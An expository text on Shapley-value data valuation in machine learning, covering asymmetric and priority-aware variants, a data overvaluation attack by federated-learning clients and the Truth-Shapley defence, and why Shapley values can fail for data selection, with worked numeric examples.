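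The 2025 version of Asymmetric Data Shapley treats training rounds as the ordered groups. Zheng and colleagues argue that the ordinary Shapley value would require retraining along histories that never happened. A company that fine-tunes someone else's language model may not even have the earlier training data. They acknowledge that their calculation matches the federated Shapley value in federated learning, so identical clients can again be paid different amounts. The method is better suited to deciding which dataset to add next.

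In the fine-tuning experiment, a simulated company bought one of three datasets in each of 30 rounds. With all four language models, the asymmetric rule chose cleaner datasets than leave-one-out or random choice. But the three datasets in a round belonged to the same group, so the rule was the ordinary Shapley value applied to the current model. The experiment therefore supports using the Shapley value over leave-one-out, but it doesn't show that dropping symmetry helps.

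The evidence about order may also be uncertain. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* gives the example of a conference that treats papers posted before a certain date as prior work, even though papers posted a day apart have almost the same claim to priority. Its method makes orders that violate a priority less likely instead of excluding them. In our example, we could multiply the weight of every order in which b joins before a by e^(−β):

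| β | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | 5 | 0 |
| 1 | 5.12 | 1.88 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | 6.67 | 0.33 | 5 | 0 |

The paper recommends reporting values for a range of β settings, because no later task can show which β is right. A data market would still have to choose one β before paying anyone.

Lee and colleagues tested how much values depend on the graph when the things being valued are input features instead of training data. In a model that predicts income from 12 features, adding or removing one arrow usually changed the values by less than 5% overall, but a few arrows had a much larger effect. They argue that some sensitivity is appropriate, because it should matter who made a discovery first. This sensitivity also gives contributors a reason to dispute the arrows that affect their payments.

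### When additivity is hard to defend

The fairness argument for additivity is that a contributor's total payment shouldn't depend on whether the buyer makes one payment or several. This argument doesn't apply to an F1 score on a merged test set, which isn't the sum of the scores on its parts.

It also doesn't apply if the buyer needs good results on several tests at once. Suppose a hospital will buy a diagnostic model only if it passes tests for two diseases. An additive rule can still divide the payment for the model, but separate values for the two tests wouldn't add up to that payment, because passing only one test is worth nothing to the hospital. Additivity would still help to single out the Shapley value, but it would do little to explain what makes this payment fair.

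### Misreporting data during the valuation

Another objection is that additive rules can make cheating easy. *Data Overvaluation Attack and Truthful Data Valuation* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025; a different team from Asymmetric Data Shapley's) studies federated learning and similar settings, where a server calculates the values by asking clients to retrain on many subsets. The server never sees the clients' data, so it can't easily check whether a client uses the requested records.

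Under an additive rule of the kind they study, a client's total value is a weighted sum of utilities:

$$\phi_i=\sum_S \beta_i(S)\,v(S)$$

The client can work out in advance whether each weight β is positive or negative. For the sum of a client's Shapley values, β is positive if the client owns a larger share of the subset than of the full dataset. The client can then use better data than requested when β is positive and worse data when it is negative.

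Suppose one client owns a and c, and another owns b and d. The honest totals are 8.5 and 3.5. The first client can cheat on three subsets:

| Subset requested | Data actually used | Honest utility | Reported utility | Weight | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| {a} | {a, c} | 6 | 12 | 1/6 | 1 |
| {c} | {a, c} | 3 | 12 | 1/6 | 1.5 |
| {b, c, d} | {a, b, d} | 12 | 6 | −1/6 | 1 |

The client's total rises from 8.5 to 12, and the other client gets nothing. The final model hasn't changed, because the clients trained it before the valuation began. The values still satisfy all four axioms for the reported utilities, but those utilities are no longer the true ones.

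Zheng and colleagues tested the attack with three clients and 11 or 12 blocks of data. The clients held different records, different features of the same records, or a mixture. The table shows the average increase in the attacker's value:

| Rule | Different records | Different features | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 139% | 106% | 210% |
| Banzhaf value | 348% | 81% | 262% |
| Beta(4,1) | 16% | 0% | 0% |
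| Truth-Shapley | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Leave-one-out values rose by even larger percentages, up to 53,265%, but mainly because the honest values were close to zero.

Truth-Shapley, a defence against clients who lie about their data, first calculates each client's Shapley value with its whole dataset as one player. It then divides this value among the client's blocks of data, using the value the client would have received with only some of those blocks. A client's total therefore depends only on models trained with complete datasets, and lying about part of a dataset can't change that total. The guarantee assumes that each client believes its complete, honest dataset will produce the best model.

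This two-step calculation gives the Owen value, with each client's data as a cluster. In our example, a, b, c and d get 3.75, 3, 5.25 and 0. The two copies get different values because they belong to different clients. Truth-Shapley therefore keeps additivity and gives up symmetry between different clients' records. Additivity makes profitable lies easier to calculate, but a client might still find such lies under a rule that isn't additive.

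The defence also conflicts with the protection against splitting data among several accounts. Summing the values of individual records provides that protection but allows this attack, while Truth-Shapley prevents the attack but makes splitting profitable again. A market that holds all the data and does the retraining itself doesn't face this attack, so it can choose a rule that prevents gains from splitting.

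### Fair according to which utility?

All the axioms take the utility as given. In the two-topic test, c gets nothing if the platform tests only the first topic, and 5 of the 6 units if it tests only the second. The Shapley value satisfies every axiom in both cases. On the full test, c has the highest value, but if the first topic counts more than 1.5 times as much as the second, a and b rank above c.

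Hannah Diehl and Ashia Wilson argue in *The surprising amount of arbitrariness in Shapley-value data valuation* that the many choices practitioners make in turning a learning task into a game threaten the fairness that the axioms are supposed to provide. Tamine and colleagues found that just replacing accuracy with F1 partly reversed the ranking of the data in a credit dataset.

A defender of the axioms could reply that every performance-based valuation has this problem, including leave-one-out. Additivity even helps, because a platform can publish separate values for each test topic and let people see how different weights would change the payments. It helps less with choices that don't just reweight scores, such as which learning algorithm to use or how to fill in missing entries. A platform can make those choices before it sees the values, so that it can't pick the ones that favour particular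 contributors, though the choices may still be arbitrary.

### Fair credit is not useful selection

In the four-point example, c has the highest Shapley value. But if we could keep only one point, we should keep a or b, each of which has a utility of 6 alone, compared with 3 for c. A Shapley value averages over many subsets, while selection depends on the performance of one subset.

*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three clients and a test set drawn equally from three sources, A, B and C. In one case, each client has data from a different source. In the other, clients 1 and 2 both have data from A and B, and client 3 has data from C.

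| Clients included | Utility, separate sources | Utility, overlapping sources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

Every client's Shapley value is 1/3 in both cases. If we can keep two clients, any pair will do in the first case, but in the second we need client 3. We can't tell from the Shapley values which case we are in.

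Wang and colleagues prove that this problem is general. The Shapley formula reduces 2^n − 1 subset utilities to n values, so many different utility functions produce the same values. Except in trivial comparisons, such as all the data against none, two utility functions with identical Shapley values can rank the same two subsets in opposite orders. If we know nothing else about the utility function, no method of comparing subsets by their Shapley values can guarantee better results than guessing. The proof also covers leave-one-out and the Banzhaf value. It is a worst-case result, so it doesn't mean that selecting data by Shapley value is usually no better than selecting at random.

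Selecting the points with the highest Shapley values works in some cases. Suppose a dataset contains k clean points and some bad ones, and replacing a bad point with a clean one never lowers the utility. Then the k points with the highest Shapley values are an optimal subset of size k. Selection works for every size if we can give each point a fixed score such that the utility depends only on the sum of the scores and never falls as the sum rises. Some simple classifiers meet this condition when tested on a single point.

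Their experiments show the same pattern. They trained logistic regression on subsets chosen by Shapley value and compared them with 50,000 random subsets of each size. On clean data, the chosen subsets sometimes did slightly better than the random average and sometimes worse, and they did far worse than the best random subset. When many labels were wrong, the chosen subsets came close to or beat the best random subset. This helps explain why Shapley values do well at finding flipped labels but give mixed results on clean data.

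Wang and colleagues also suggest a way to predict whether selection will work. They fit a utility based on a sum of fixed scores, reusing the subsets already evaluated for the Shapley estimates so that the original model needs no extra training. Selection generally worked better when the fit was close, but it sometimes worked when the fit was poor, so a poor fit was less informative.

### Why duplicates are a problem for selection

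Symmetry can cause bad selections. *When Do Score-Based Data Valuation Methods Work, and Why?* (2026), a workshop paper, constructs datasets in which many points are duplicates. Suppose a dataset has ten copies of each of eleven facts. One fact is worth 1 and the other ten are worth 0.99 each, however many copies we include. Each copy's Shapley value is a tenth of its fact's value, so the ten highest values all belong to copies of the fact worth 1. Choosing those ten points gives a utility of 1, while choosing one copy of that fact and one copy each of nine others would give 9.91.

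The failure occurs even though the Shapley values are exact, more data never hurts, and the utility has diminishing returns. Leave-one-out also fails, because every point has a copy, so its value is zero. The paper also proves that sampling points with probability proportional to their Shapley values can perform just as badly on a different dataset.

We can avoid the problem by choosing points one at a time and recalculating what each remaining point would add. After we choose one copy, the others add nothing. If returns diminish and adding data never hurts, this method guarantees at least 63% of the best possible utility.

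Fixed values also come with a guarantee if the data isn't too redundant. If each point adds at least half as much utility to all the other data as it does alone, the points with the highest Shapley values achieve at least 22% of the best possible utility, and those with the highest leave-one-out values achieve at least 39%. These are minimums, so they don't show that leave-one-out is usually better.

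The paper recommends removing near-duplicates first and making sure the data covers all the important cases. Coverage matters because points in small datasets can be complementary, which violates diminishing returns. For example, a classifier may need examples from both sides of a boundary before either is useful. In tests with logistic regression and a small neural network, these violations became smaller as the dataset grew.

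### Is the evidence for dividing credit any stronger?

One reply to these failures is that Shapley designed his axioms for dividing the proceeds of joint work. Two people who independently supply the same useful fact may each deserve half the credit, even though a model needs the fact only once. It is consistent to pay them equally and then train on one copy, so bad selections of training data are not evidence that the payments are unfair.

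The case for using Shapley values to divide credit rests mostly on argument, not experiments. We can test a selection of data by training a model on it, but we have no comparable test for what a contributor deserves. Shapley's theorem shows that anyone who accepts all four axioms must accept the formula, not that they should accept the axioms when contributors can copy data, choose when to supply it or lie about it.

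Many data valuation experiments test selection, by removing low-valued data, or error detection, by finding flipped labels. Experiments on whether contributors consider payments based on data values fair, and whether those payments lead them to supply better data, would be more relevant to data markets. For now, the clearest experimental support for Shapley values is in finding bad data, a task for which the values don't need to satisfy the axioms.
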